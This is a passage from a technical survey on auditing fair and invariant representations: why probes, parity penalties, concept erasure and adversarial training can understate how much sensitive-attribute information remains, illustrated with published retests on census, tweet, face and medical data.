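No smaller bound would hold for every classifier, because a malicious bank could use the best probe as its lending rule. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) proves this and shows that the best probe outputs "yes" whenever the probability of S = 1 given H is at least the share of S = 1 in the population. This threshold equals the usual 50% only when the groups are equally common.

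*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) credits the inequality to Feldman, McNamara, Madras and their colleagues. The short proof above is essentially the one Madras and colleagues gave, and Feldman and colleagues had already used its main step. They imagined Alice, who makes hiring decisions, and Bob, who must check them without seeing her algorithm. Bob tries to predict the protected attribute from the data Alice uses. Any biased hiring rule would let him do this by guessing that everyone hired belongs to the majority group.

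Feldman and colleagues wanted to certify the 80% rule, though, which concerns the ratio of the groups' hiring rates, and balanced accuracy controls that ratio less well than the difference between the rates. If Alice hires 40% of the minority group and breaks the rule, Bob can achieve a balanced accuracy of at least 55%. If she hires 4%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from guessing. McNamara and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which a decision rule accepts very few people, all from one group. The ratio of acceptance rates is then as bad as possible, but the difference is close to zero.

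The theorem extends to two of the other scores. It covers averaged probabilities, because one can treat a predicted probability of 0.7 as a classifier that outputs "yes" 70% of the time. Madras and colleagues also proved a version for their sum of gaps in error rates, in which the probe receives the true label along with H. That version concerns conditional rather than marginal independence.

The proof also shows what a probe gains from access to H. The probe it constructs uses only the output of g. If an auditor gave a probe only the predictions Ŷ, its best balanced accuracy would correspond exactly to the discrimination of the classifier that produced them. With access to H, the best probe corresponds to the most discriminatory classifier that anyone could build on H.

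### Why majority-level accuracy leaves so much room

The theorem requires balanced accuracy, but researchers often report plain accuracy. In the medical example, no probe beats the 90% accuracy of always guessing the more common class. Yet an insurer could refuse cover to everyone whose bit of H is 1. It would then refuse 80% of people with the condition and 10% of the rest, so the discrimination would be 0.7. The best balanced accuracy is 85%, from which the theorem gives the same discrimination, 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7.

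Madras and colleagues published a similar example in which 5% of people belong to the smaller group. The best guess of a person's group is always the larger one, but a classifier can still reach a discrimination of about 0.37.

How bad can it get? Let m be the larger group's share of the population and a the best plain accuracy of any probe. A probe's overall error is a weighted average of its error rates in the two groups, so it is at most m times their sum. The sum is therefore at least (1 − a)/m for every probe. Since 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1 is one minus that sum,

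discrimination ≤ 1 − (1 − a)/m.

When no probe beats the majority guess, a = m and the limits are as follows. Some representation attains each of them.

| Share of the larger group | Largest discrimination compatible with majority-level accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.89 |
| 95% | 0.95 |

When the groups are the same size, plain accuracy is as good as balanced accuracy. With a 90:10 split, the representation may still carry a lot of information about the group even if no probe beats the majority guess.

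In the insurance records, about 74% of the patients were in the larger age group. A separate network trained to predict the age group was right 78.7% of the time on the representation from the ordinary network and 76.1% of the time on the one from adversarial training. The second accuracy is close to what always guessing the larger group would give. Even if no probe could do better than these two accuracies, the formula would still allow discrimination of up to 0.71 for the first representation and 0.68 for the second. The true maxima may be much lower, but the accuracies don't establish that.

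Unequal group sizes may also help explain conflicting results from Louizos and colleagues. On the German credit dataset, their probes suggested that every method's representation was invariant to the sensitive variable, but the discrimination score suggested that the method of Zemel and colleagues retained some information about it. If the best balanced accuracy were 50%, no classifier using that representation could discriminate at all. Either the probes missed some of this information, or plain accuracy hid it, or the gap was due to chance, which is plausible in a dataset of 1,000 people.

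For a factor with many values, the theorem applies to one pair of groups at a time. The relevant probe for disc(y) must separate the protected products from the rest, which may be far easier than naming the product. When H reveals only which half of the 50-product catalogue a review belongs to, a probe for the product is right 4% of the time. But if the favoured products all lie in one half, a classifier that predicts "positive" for exactly that half has a discrimination of 1. The low probe accuracy that Bouvier and colleagues reported is therefore weak evidence about how large disc(y) could become.

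### Two lower bounds on one quantity

Both published scores give lower bounds on d, up to sampling error. If a probe has balanced accuracy b, then d is at least 2b − 1, and if a classifier has discrimination c, then d is at least c. An auditor who has both scores can use the larger bound.

High scores are therefore informative. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network has a gap of 0.189 in its predictions, so some probe on its last hidden layer must reach a balanced accuracy of about 59.5%, even if no one has found it. After moderate adversarial training, the gap is 0.032, which guarantees a probe with a balanced accuracy of 51.6%, but another probe could still reach 90%.

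Reporting both scores does not solve this, because both are lower bounds on d, and low values do not limit how large d can be. To cap d, the auditor needs the best possible probe or an upper bound on that probe's balanced accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues note that the best probe is hard to approximate accurately because it depends on how likely each value of H is within each group, which is intractable to compute for neural network encoders. McNamara and colleagues add that a company that cares only about accuracy on its own task may prefer to test with a weak learner, because this makes the representation look fair.

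## When the probe cannot read the information

A probe can find only the patterns that its family of functions can express. Logistic regression, for example, uses a weighted sum of the coordinates of H, so it misses any group difference that leaves the average of every coordinate unchanged. The published evidence of invariance for Learned Fair Representations, the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, looked strong, but a different probe still recovered S.

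### What the parity penalty equalises

Zemel and colleagues place K prototypes, v₁ to v_K, in the same space as the input data. Their encoder gives a person x a weight for each prototype:

Mₖ(x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

Here d is a distance, so nearby prototypes get large weights, and a person's weights add up to 1. The prediction of Y is a weighted sum of them. Training moves the prototypes and adjusts how much each input column counts towards the distance. It minimises a combination of the error in reconstructing x from the prototypes, the error in predicting Y, and a parity penalty:

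Σₖ | average Mₖ in the protected group − average Mₖ among everyone else |

Each weight is also the probability that the encoder assigns the person to that prototype, so the average Mₖ in a group is the chance that a random member of the group gets prototype k. On the Adult test data, this chance differed between men and women by at most 0.0027 for any prototype. Zemel and colleagues inferred that the mutual information between S and the prototype was very small, and that S had been "essentially forgotten".

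For a prototype drawn at random, the inference is reasonable. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, so even with 50 prototypes it would be at most 25 × 0.0027, or about 0.07. This limits the best probe to a balanced accuracy of about 53%.

But a vendor may receive the weights themselves instead of a random draw. In an experiment on reusing the representation, Zemel and colleagues gave a new classifier all K weights for each person. The 0.0027 doesn't limit what a classifier can learn from those weights.

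### How equal averages can hide the group

Louizos and colleagues retrained the method with 50 prototypes. On Adult, it had the lowest discrimination and the highest accuracy on Y of the methods they compared, but a random forest still recovered information about gender from the representation. They pointed out that the penalty constrains only averages, and described a case where one group's weights are always 0 or 1 while the other group's lie in between.

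Here is a version with two prototypes and two groups of equal size:

| | Weights on the two prototypes |
|---|---|
| Group 0 | (0.5, 0.5) for everyone |
| Group 1 | (1, 0) for half the members, (0, 1) for the other half |

The average weights are (0.5, 0.5) in both groups, so the parity penalty is zero. A randomly drawn prototype is equally likely to be either one in both groups, so it reveals nothing about the group. Yet a person's weights identify their group with certainty.

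Zemel's own probe cannot read the information. It computes ŝ = u₁M₁ + u₂M₂ and scores ŝ without thresholding it. Let m be the average of u₁ and u₂.

1. In group 0, ŝ is always m. The correct answer is 0, so the error is |m|.
2. In group 1, ŝ is u₁ or u₂, so it averages m. The correct answer is 1, and the average error is at least |1 − m|.
3. These two errors add up to at least 1, so the average error over everyone is at least 0.5.
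4. The score is one minus the average error, so it is at most 0.5, whatever the values of u₁ and u₂.

A probe that applies one threshold does better. If it predicts group 1 whenever M₁ is above 0.75 and group 0 otherwise, it correctly classifies all of group 0 and half of group 1, which is 75% of people. A probe with two thresholds can classify everyone correctly by predicting group 0 when M₁ is between 0.25 and 0.75 and group 1 otherwise. Decision trees split on thresholds like these, and a random forest combines many trees.

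The four-step argument relies only on the averages being equal, so it works for any number of prototypes. Once the parity penalty reaches zero, Zemel's probe cannot score above 0.5 on groups of equal size, whatever else the weights contain. Any prediction that is a linear combination of the weights also has the same average in both groups, so its averaged discrimination is zero. A small parity gap, a low probe score and low averaged discrimination are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

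This also explains the apparent conflict on the Adult dataset. Discrimination was low because one classifier's predictions were similar for men and women. The random forest used differences that this classifier ignored, and another user of the representation could exploit them too. In the two-prototype example, a bank that approves everyone with M₁ above 0.75 approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, so its discrimination is 0.5. If it instead approves everyone with M₁ between 0.25 and 0.75, it approves all of group 0 and nobody in group 1, so its discrimination is 1.

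### No probe is always the strongest

The results for the Variational Fair Autoencoder, the method that Louizos and colleagues proposed, suggest that auditors should not always use a random forest.

An autoencoder compresses its input into H and reconstructs the input from it. In this version the decoder also receives S directly, so H doesn't need to carry S for the reconstruction to succeed. The model's prior treats H and S as independent, but dependence can still appear in training. The researchers therefore added a penalty on a kernel distance between the groups' representations, which compares more than their averages.

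They tested the representations, including those of the reviews and faces described earlier, with logistic regression and a random forest:

| Data and nuisance factor | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, age group | about chance | above chance |
| Amazon reviews, product category | 56.2–59.9% | 53.3–56.2% |
| Yale faces, lighting direction | 56.5% | 43.5% |

Only the forest detected any of the information in the health records, but logistic regression led by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points on every pair of Amazon review categories.

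A likely reason is that the two probes combine evidence differently. Suppose that H has 50 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and that the groups' averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each. The best guess from a single coordinate is right 52% of the time, but the best guess from the sum of all 50 is right 64% of the time. Logistic regression computes such a sum directly. A tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it needs many splits, and a lot of data, to approximate the sum. The two-prototype example favours the tree because all the information is in one coordinate and none of it is in the average.

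The Yale faces also show that a probe's accuracy on the raw input is a poor guide to its strength. The two probes scored 96.1% and 95.2% on the raw images but were 13 points apart on the representation. An auditor who had chosen the forest because it did well on the raw images would have substantially underestimated how much information about the lighting was left.

Removing some of that information helped with the main task. Accuracy at recognising the person rose from 78% on the raw images to 84.6%. For the Amazon reviews, sentiment accuracy in the new category was higher than with Ganin's adversarial method on nine of the twelve pairs. Louizos and colleagues cautioned, though, that completely removing information about the domain doesn't guarantee better predictions. A gain in accuracy also doesn't show invariance, since a model can improve while the lighting can still be predicted from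 H more than half the time.

### Usable information

If the answer depends on the probe, one option is to make the probe part of the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by first fixing a predictive family V, the set of models that an observer is allowed to use. Each model outputs a probability for every value of S, and the observer may always ignore H. The usable information that H provides about S is then

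I_V(H → S) = (lowest cross-entropy in V without H) − (lowest cross-entropy in V with H).

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information. If V is smaller, it is the part of the mutual information that the observer can exploit. (This holds for a discrete S, provided that V includes every constant guess.) In the two-prototype example, the value for the same people depends on the observer:

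| What the observer has | Usable information about the group |
|---|---|
| One prototype, drawn at random | 0 bits |
| Both weights and logistic regression | 0 bits |
| Both weights and one threshold on M₁ | 0.31 bits |
| Both weights and two thresholds on M₁ | 1 bit |

The first zero occurs because a random draw destroys the information, so no method can recover it. The second occurs because the best logistic regression predicts a 50% chance of each group for everyone, even though the weights still contain the full bit.

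Xu and colleagues use intercepted messages to illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader who cannot break the code, the usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the message increases the usable information, although no processing can increase the message's mutual information with the plans.

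An auditor therefore can't treat low usable information as a permanent property of H, because a user might transform H before applying a simple model. In the two-prototype example, adding a column containing (M₁ − 0.5)², which is 0 for group 0 and 0.25 for group 1, lets logistic regression separate the groups perfectly.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tried a learned version of this. They trained encoders to hide an attribute, and a separate network to predict that attribute from the original inputs. They then fitted a transformation from the censored representation to the separate network's internal representation, and ran the probe on the result. Accuracy rose in all ten cases. For a representation trained to hide which of 365 kinds of scene a photograph showed, it rose from 12.6% to 19.7%, compared with 1.4% for guessing. The original probe already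 had two hidden layers, so its low score may have come as much from how they trained it as from limits on what it could express.

Fixing the family does have a statistical advantage. Mutual information is notoriously difficult to estimate when H has many dimensions. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from n examples is off by no more than

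4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / n),

where R measures how easily the family can fit random noise and B limits the size of the log probabilities. This is a bound in both directions, unlike the lower bound that an ordinary probe provides. But it covers only the chosen family, and it assumes that the auditor has found the best model in it. That is realistic for logistic regression, whereas training a neural network gives no such assurance.

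The bound can also be loose. Suppose the models never assign a probability below 5%, so B is about 3, and the auditor wants 95% confidence. With 10,000 examples, the second term alone is about 0.24 bits, nearly a quarter of the 1 bit of information in an evenly split binary attribute. Reducing it to 0.024 bits takes a million examples. A richer family also increases R, so an auditor who wants to cover more users needs even more data.

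Xu and colleagues also tested whether protection against one family carries over to others. They used three:

- a vote among the training examples, with nearby examples counting more;
- a neural network with two layers;
- a neural network with three layers.

On the Adult, German credit and health datasets, the researchers trained each representation to minimise the information usable by one of three families of probes, then attacked it with all three. A family usually extracted the least from the representation trained against it. In one case, they trained against a nearest-neighbour vote, and a two-dimensional plot showed the groups more evenly spread, as intended, but the two-layer network still reached an AUC of 0.857.

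That result also weakens another common kind of evidence, the two-dimensional plot. Such a plot discards most of what a 50-dimensional vector contains, so it is a weak probe too. Louizos and colleagues had published a similar plot for the Adult dataset, in which men and women became "practically indistinguishable".

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses usable information for a different purpose, to compare the representations of different models. The choice of the family of functions controls how complex a transformation from one representation to the other may be.

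### Erasing what a linear probe can find

Concept erasure edits an existing representation so that a stated family of probes can no longer predict S from it. The linear case has an exact solution. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that the average of H is the same in every group if and only if no linear predictor of S can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy.

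One direction of the proof is short:

1. Take any linear predictor and replace each person's vector with the average vector of that person's group. Because the loss is convex, this cannot increase the average loss.
2. If the group averages are equal, everyone now has the same vector, so the predictor gives everyone the same output.
3. The original predictor therefore did no better than some constant guess.

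Zemel's parity penalty is designed to produce this condition. When the penalty is zero, the prototype weights already meet the condition, so linear predictors cannot recover group from them. *LEACE* would therefore leave the two-prototype example unchanged, and a decision tree would still identify everyone's group.

The restriction to convex losses also matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. The rule "answer group 1 if M₁ is above 0.75" is a linear classifier that is right 75% of the time. A user can find this rule by searching for good thresholds, but not by fitting logistic regression in the usual way.

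When the averages differ, the method rescales H so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions in which the group averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. Among all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance. For a binary S, it removes only one direction.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured what remains. They took representations of celebrity photographs from four image models, each with 768 dimensions, and used the method to erase attributes such as high cheekbones. They fitted the erasure and the probes on different people, and tested on people whom neither had seen. The ranges below cover averages for the four models:

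| Probe for the erased attribute | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit the erasure | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The score in the first row follows from the theorem, so it would be 0.5 whatever the representation contained. The second is slightly above chance because averages that match in one sample differ a little in another. The third shows that a small network could still recover most of the information the method was supposed to erase.

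### Larger families and the same problem

A natural next step is to erase what nonlinear probes can find. Kernels let a linear method work with many new features computed from the coordinates of H, such as their squares and products. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used kernels for erasure in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. They removed one direction in this larger space, then trained a network to produce ordinary vectors that matched the result.

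They worked with GloVe vectors, which represent single words, and tried to hide whether a word was associated with men or women. Before erasure, probes with every kernel were right more than 99% of the time. Afterwards the accuracies were as follows:

| Kernel used for erasure | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Same kind of kernel, different settings | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
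| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

Changing the probe's settings was enough to undo most of the protection. The small network reached 97% against every kernel tested, including two mixtures of several kernels. Extending the two-prototype example helps explain why. An engineer could equalise the averages of both M₁ and M₁², which would stop a linear probe that uses squares, but the groups could still differ in the average of some other function of the weights.

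Ravfogel and colleagues also found no clear ranking of the kernels by strength. Linear probes scored 54% to 65%. Probes with a sigmoid kernel, which is nonlinear, scored 49% on almost everything, so an auditor using only that kernel would have approved every version.

Other measures improved even though gender remained easy to recover. On a standard test of how close male and female names are to words for scientific and artistic fields, the bias score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. Linear erasure may therefore be as good as the nonlinear versions for weakening stereotyped associations between words, but the lower score is not evidence that H and S are independent.

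Ravfogel and colleagues also applied a Gaussian kernel to short biographies encoded by BERT, a language model. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 76.9% to 74.2%, so most of the useful information remained. But they concluded that protecting against a diverse set of nonlinear probes was still an open problem.

### When a limited guarantee is enough

A probe's failure to find information is still useful evidence if the people who use H are limited in the same way as the probe, because they can't use that information either. *LEACE* makes a similar argument for cases where another part of the same model uses H. It argues that if no classifier in a family can beat a constant guess at S, the model can't use S either, provided that the family is expressive enough relative to the model. The paper cites evidence that neural networks often encode features linearly, which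 suggests that linear erasure may be enough in practice. Because nonlinear layers could recover what a linear probe misses, the paper also proposes applying the erasure at every layer.

The reply works best when one organisation controls how everyone uses H. Suppose a bank sets each applicant's interest rate in proportion to a fixed weighted sum of H's coordinates. If the averages of H are equal for men and women, their average rates will be equal too, whatever else H contains. But if the bank compares the same sum with a cut-off to decide who gets a loan, equal averages no longer guarantee equal approval rates, as the two-prototype example shows. The limit has to cover everything done to H, including thresholds, added columns and earlier transformations.

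Even for users who really are linear, the guarantee has a price. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, which might share representations so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. S was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. About 88% of images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so erasing the tube linearly also removed much of what a linear model needs for the diagnosis:

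| Task and model | AUC before erasure | AUC after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Diagnosis, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Chest tube, attacker who knows the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |

Users with linear models, the only ones the guarantee covered, lost the most accuracy. Users with neural networks lost little, but an attacker with a neural network could still tell which patients had had a tube.

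Part of the difficulty is the conflict between marginal and conditional independence, which has a linear counterpart. He and colleagues prove that when the diagnosis and the tube are associated, the averages cannot match both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis, unless the representation loses its linear information about the diagnosis. They proposed equalising the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. This raised the linear model's AUC for the diagnosis back to 0.865 and left the attacker's score about the same, at 0.767.

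The case for a limited guarantee is much weaker when the producer publishes H or sends it to strangers. Xu and colleagues point out that cryptographers also protect messages against only a restricted class of attackers. But that class includes anyone using an attack that could realistically be computed, and cryptographers rely on problems believed to be hard for all of these attackers. A guarantee against linear probes does not cover attacks that anyone with labelled examples and an ordinary computer can carry out, such as the probe with one hidden layer that recovered the information from the word vectors.

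## When the representation was trained against the probe

A probe that can express the right pattern may still miss it if the encoder was trained to defeat that probe. Adversarial training does this deliberately. It usually removes some information about S, but the resulting low probe score can be badly misleading.

### How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, a third network joins the encoder and the classifier: a probe, called the adversary, that predicts S from H. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write the procedure as two minimisations that run at the same time:

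- The adversary minimises loss(S).
- The encoder and classifier minimise loss(Y) − loss(S).

Both losses are cross-entropies. Because of the minus sign, the encoder's own loss falls when the adversary does badly. One training step goes like this:

1. The encoder computes H for a batch of examples, and the classifier and the adversary make their predictions.
2. The software computes the gradient of each loss, which gives the effect of a small change in any weight.
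3. The classifier and the adversary adjust their weights to reduce their own losses.
4. Before the adversary's gradient reaches the encoder, a gradient reversal layer multiplies it by −λ. The encoder's update therefore makes Y easier to predict and S harder.

The reversal layer leaves H unchanged in the forward pass, so one ordinary training run can update all three networks. λ sets the weight of hiding S relative to predicting Y. Ganin and colleagues used this layer to hide the domain.

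Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, analysed the case where the networks have unlimited capacity and training time. The best adversary then outputs the true probability of each value of S given H. Against this adversary, the encoder must maximise the uncertainty about S that remains once H is known. When S helps to predict Y, this objective conflicts with predicting Y, and λ sets the trade-off between them, so even the ideal encoder may leave some information about S in H.

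### Why an adversary at chance level proves little

In practice, an adversary gets only a few updates before the encoder changes again, so it is always somewhat out of date. Suppose H is a single number, with men near +1 and women near −1, and the adversary has learned to predict "man" when H is positive. The reversed gradient pushes the men's values down and the women's up. If they pass each other, the men end near −1 and the women near +1, and the adversary is wrong about everyone. It then learns the opposite rule, and the encoder pushes the groups back. Over a full cycle the adversary is right about half the time, yet at most moments a new probe could classify everyone correctly.

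Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, found this kind of circling in a toy game where each network had a single weight. With the classifier's weight held at zero, the encoder and the adversary circled the equilibrium without settling. Roy and Boddeti describe the training adversary as a proxy for the unknown one that will attack later. They also changed the encoder's goal, rewarding it for making the adversary's probabilities even rather than its answers wrong. On the Yale faces, a new adversary recovered the lighting direction 40% of the time, compared with 57% when the encoder was trained with Xie and colleagues' method and about 20% for guessing.

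The encoder can also lower the adversary's score without cycling, by storing S in a form that the adversary decodes poorly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that this can happen with linear classifiers. Under its assumptions, a representation that keeps some of the unwanted features gives the adversary the same accuracy as one that keeps none, but has a lower combined loss, so minimizing that loss would favor the contaminated representation.

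The training adversary is therefore a poor test of invariance. A probe's score estimates how much a later user could learn about S, but adversarial training optimises the encoder to lower that score. The encoder can do this by removing the information or by changing it into a form the adversary can't detect, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. Like any probe, the adversary gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between H and S, and reducing that bound needn't reduce the mutual information itself. Moyer, Gao and colleagues make this point in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) and minimise an upper bound instead.

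The remedy is to freeze the encoder, discard the adversary and train a fresh probe.

### What fresh attackers found in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg compared the two kinds of score. Their encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word and outputs a vector of 300 numbers. They deleted emojis and user names from the tweets, then set two main tasks, which were to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis and whether it had mentioned another user. S was the tweet writer's race, gender or age group, each with two values.

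The race labels were predicted from each author's location and words, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only those with at least 80% confidence. They used African-American English and Standard American English as proxies for Black and white authors. They balanced every dataset for both Y and S, so guessing gave 50% accuracy and knowing Y did not help an attacker predict S.

During training, the adversary's accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, with the same architecture and on the same tweets:

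| Main task and nuisance factor | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Attacker, adversarially trained encoder | Accuracy on Y, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the sentiment and race setting, the adversary scored 49.0% and the attacker 56.0%. The two had the same architecture, so the adversary could have expressed the attacker's rule, and it failed because of how it was trained. Because the groups are equal in size, an accuracy of 63.1% means that a classifier built on H could have a discrimination of at least 0.26.

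Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder and adversary had merely memorised how to remove the nuisance factor from the training tweets. They trained attackers on nine tenths of the training data and tested them on the rest. The attackers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the nuisance factor had not been fully removed even from the training tweets. The attacker for sentiment and race reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, up from 56.0%.

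Rare words may explain part of the leakage. Across ten runs, the tweets whose authors' race the attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers disagreed. Those words may have appeared too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to hide their link to race. But most of the leakage came from the recurrent part of the network. When Elazar and Goldberg combined the recurrent part of a leaky encoder with the word vectors of one that leaked less, the attacker reached 67.8% accuracy. The opposite combination gave 59.3%.

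### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to fix the problem by strengthening the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained against two, three or five adversaries at once. The best attacker score for each approach, meaning the one closest to 50%, was as follows:

| Adversary used in training | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
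|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Different λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Several at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No approach was consistently best, and none removed all the leakage. Stronger adversarial training also damaged the main task. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier never did better than guessing, and with ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task. Restarting the adversary every few epochs, starting its training earlier, adding hidden layers and combining the approaches brought no further improvement.

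The balanced datasets also gave more favorable results than real data would. Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlate in the encoder's training tweets, but still trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets. The attacker predicted race with 73.5% accuracy from the ordinary encoder and 60.6% after standard adversarial training. Attackers did better when the adversary was larger, scoring between 63.8% and 69.4%. Using five adversaries lowered accuracy to 58.6%.

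### Did the attackers learn gender, or only these authors?

The gender and age data came from just 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. An attacker could do well by learning which topics the men in this group happened to write about, even if those topics are not typical of men in general.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, tested the attackers on other people's writing. For the adversarially trained encoder, the gender attacker scored 53.7% on new authors from the same collection and 50.7% on a second Twitter collection. It did no better than guessing on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. The age attacker scored 53.5% on the original collection and 55.1% on blogs, but about 50% on reviews and social media. Attackers for the ordinary encoder also mostly failed on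 other people's writing, so there may have been little general information about gender or age to remove.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the leakage was specific to the sample and would not bias the model's decisions on new data. The experiment supports the first claim well for the rules the attackers had learned. It does not establish the second, because the researchers trained the attackers on the old authors and only tested them on the new ones. An attacker trained on the new authors might have found a different rule that worked.

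They didn't retest race, where the leakage was largest. Those results stand, although race was an unusually easy target because its labels came partly from the words themselves. An auditor with many examples per person should put different people in the probe's training and test sets.

### A retest on census and credit data

Xie and colleagues had checked their own adversarial method with a fresh probe, a logistic regression. Its accuracy was close to that of always guessing the most common value of S. Moyer and colleagues retested the method with new probes that had between zero and three hidden layers, alongside the Variational Fair Autoencoder and their own method:

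| | Adult: probe for gender | Adult: accuracy on Y | German: probe for age | German: accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 67.5% | 75.2% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 88.2% | 84.2% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 88.8% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| Moyer and colleagues | 77.6% | 84.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% |

On Adult, a probe that predicts sex with 88.8% accuracy shows that a classifier using the representation could discriminate substantially. If all the probe's errors fell on women, the smaller group, it would label every man and about 34% of women "man", a gap of about 0.65 between the two rates. Any other division of the errors gives a larger gap. The method of Moyer and colleagues leaks less, but the probe's 77.6% accuracy is still ten points above that of always guessing the majority, and it implies a gap of at least 0.31.

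The retest doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The Variational Fair Autoencoder has no adversary, yet it leaked almost as much as the adversarially trained model, so stronger probes must explain part of the change since the original papers. Moyer and colleagues reproduced the autoencoder's published result when they used logistic regression, as Louizos and colleagues had. Their more specific evidence about adversarial training is that the adversary predicted gender badly at the end of training, while a new probe predicted it easily. They thought the encoder and adversary had become stuck in a poor local solution.

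They failed to replicate the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported, and acknowledged that they might have accidentally built a stronger probe. They also corrected an earlier version of their paper, in which the rival method's training had not converged properly.

On the German credit data, only the adversarial method scored above the majority guess, and Moyer and colleagues considered the methods roughly equivalent. The dataset has 1,000 people, so if a fifth of them were in the test set, the standard error would be about three percentage points. The two scores below the majority guess may reflect overfitting, so they aren't evidence of independence either.

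These figures may not be comparable with those in other papers, which differ in how they describe S. Moyer and colleagues used gender for Adult and age for German, as Zemel and colleagues had. Xie and colleagues describe S as age for Adult and gender for German, while Roy and Boddeti name gender for both. Moyer and colleagues suspected that some papers had mislabelled the attribute, because those papers cite Zemel's processing of the data.

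The probe may differ as well. Roy and Boddeti report 67.7% accuracy for recovering gender on Adult from the method of Xie and colleagues, 21 points below the figure that Moyer and colleagues found. Roy and Boddeti's accuracies on Y for this method exactly match those in the original paper, so they probably copied the leakage figure too, which would mean it came from that paper's logistic probe. Comparing the accuracy of a majority guess is a useful first check, because a difference between two papers means they are predicting different attributes or using different samples.

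### Retests of 2025 and 2026

The same gap appears in newer methods. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) retested six adversarial methods for removing private attributes from motion-sensor recordings. These methods output an altered recording rather than an internal vector, but the test is the same. An attacker passes recordings of known people through the finished system and trains a new classifier on the output. On the scale below, 0% is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, and 100% is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original recordings.

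| Private attribute | Adversary from training | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0–18% | 56–66% |
| Identity | 0–7% | 31–50% |

On face photographs, new attackers recovered between 83% and almost 100% of the possible gain for gender. Chen and colleagues' own method, which has no adversary, replaces each recording with another drawn at random according to learned probabilities. On the motion data, new attackers scored 0% for both attributes against this method. That is encouraging, but a score of zero doesn't rule out some dependence, because the scale uses plain accuracy and rounds negative values up to zero.

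Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, predicted the age of mice from gene activity. They wanted a representation that did not depend on the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform or the study that the sample came from. Their adversary was a large network, and to keep it strong they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. A fresh logistic regression still recovered considerable information about these attributes, measured by its balanced accuracy compared with that of probes trained on shuffled labels. In most cases the leakage fell as they gave the adversary more weight, though not steadily.

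A simple linear probe therefore succeeded even though the representation had been trained against a much more flexible adversary, so the adversary's lack of expressive power cannot fully explain the result. Paul and colleagues point to the conflict between hiding an attribute and predicting age when the attribute is related to age. Their model selection may also have contributed, because they kept the version from each run with the lowest error on age, which need not be the version that hid the attributes best.

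### What fresh probes can repair

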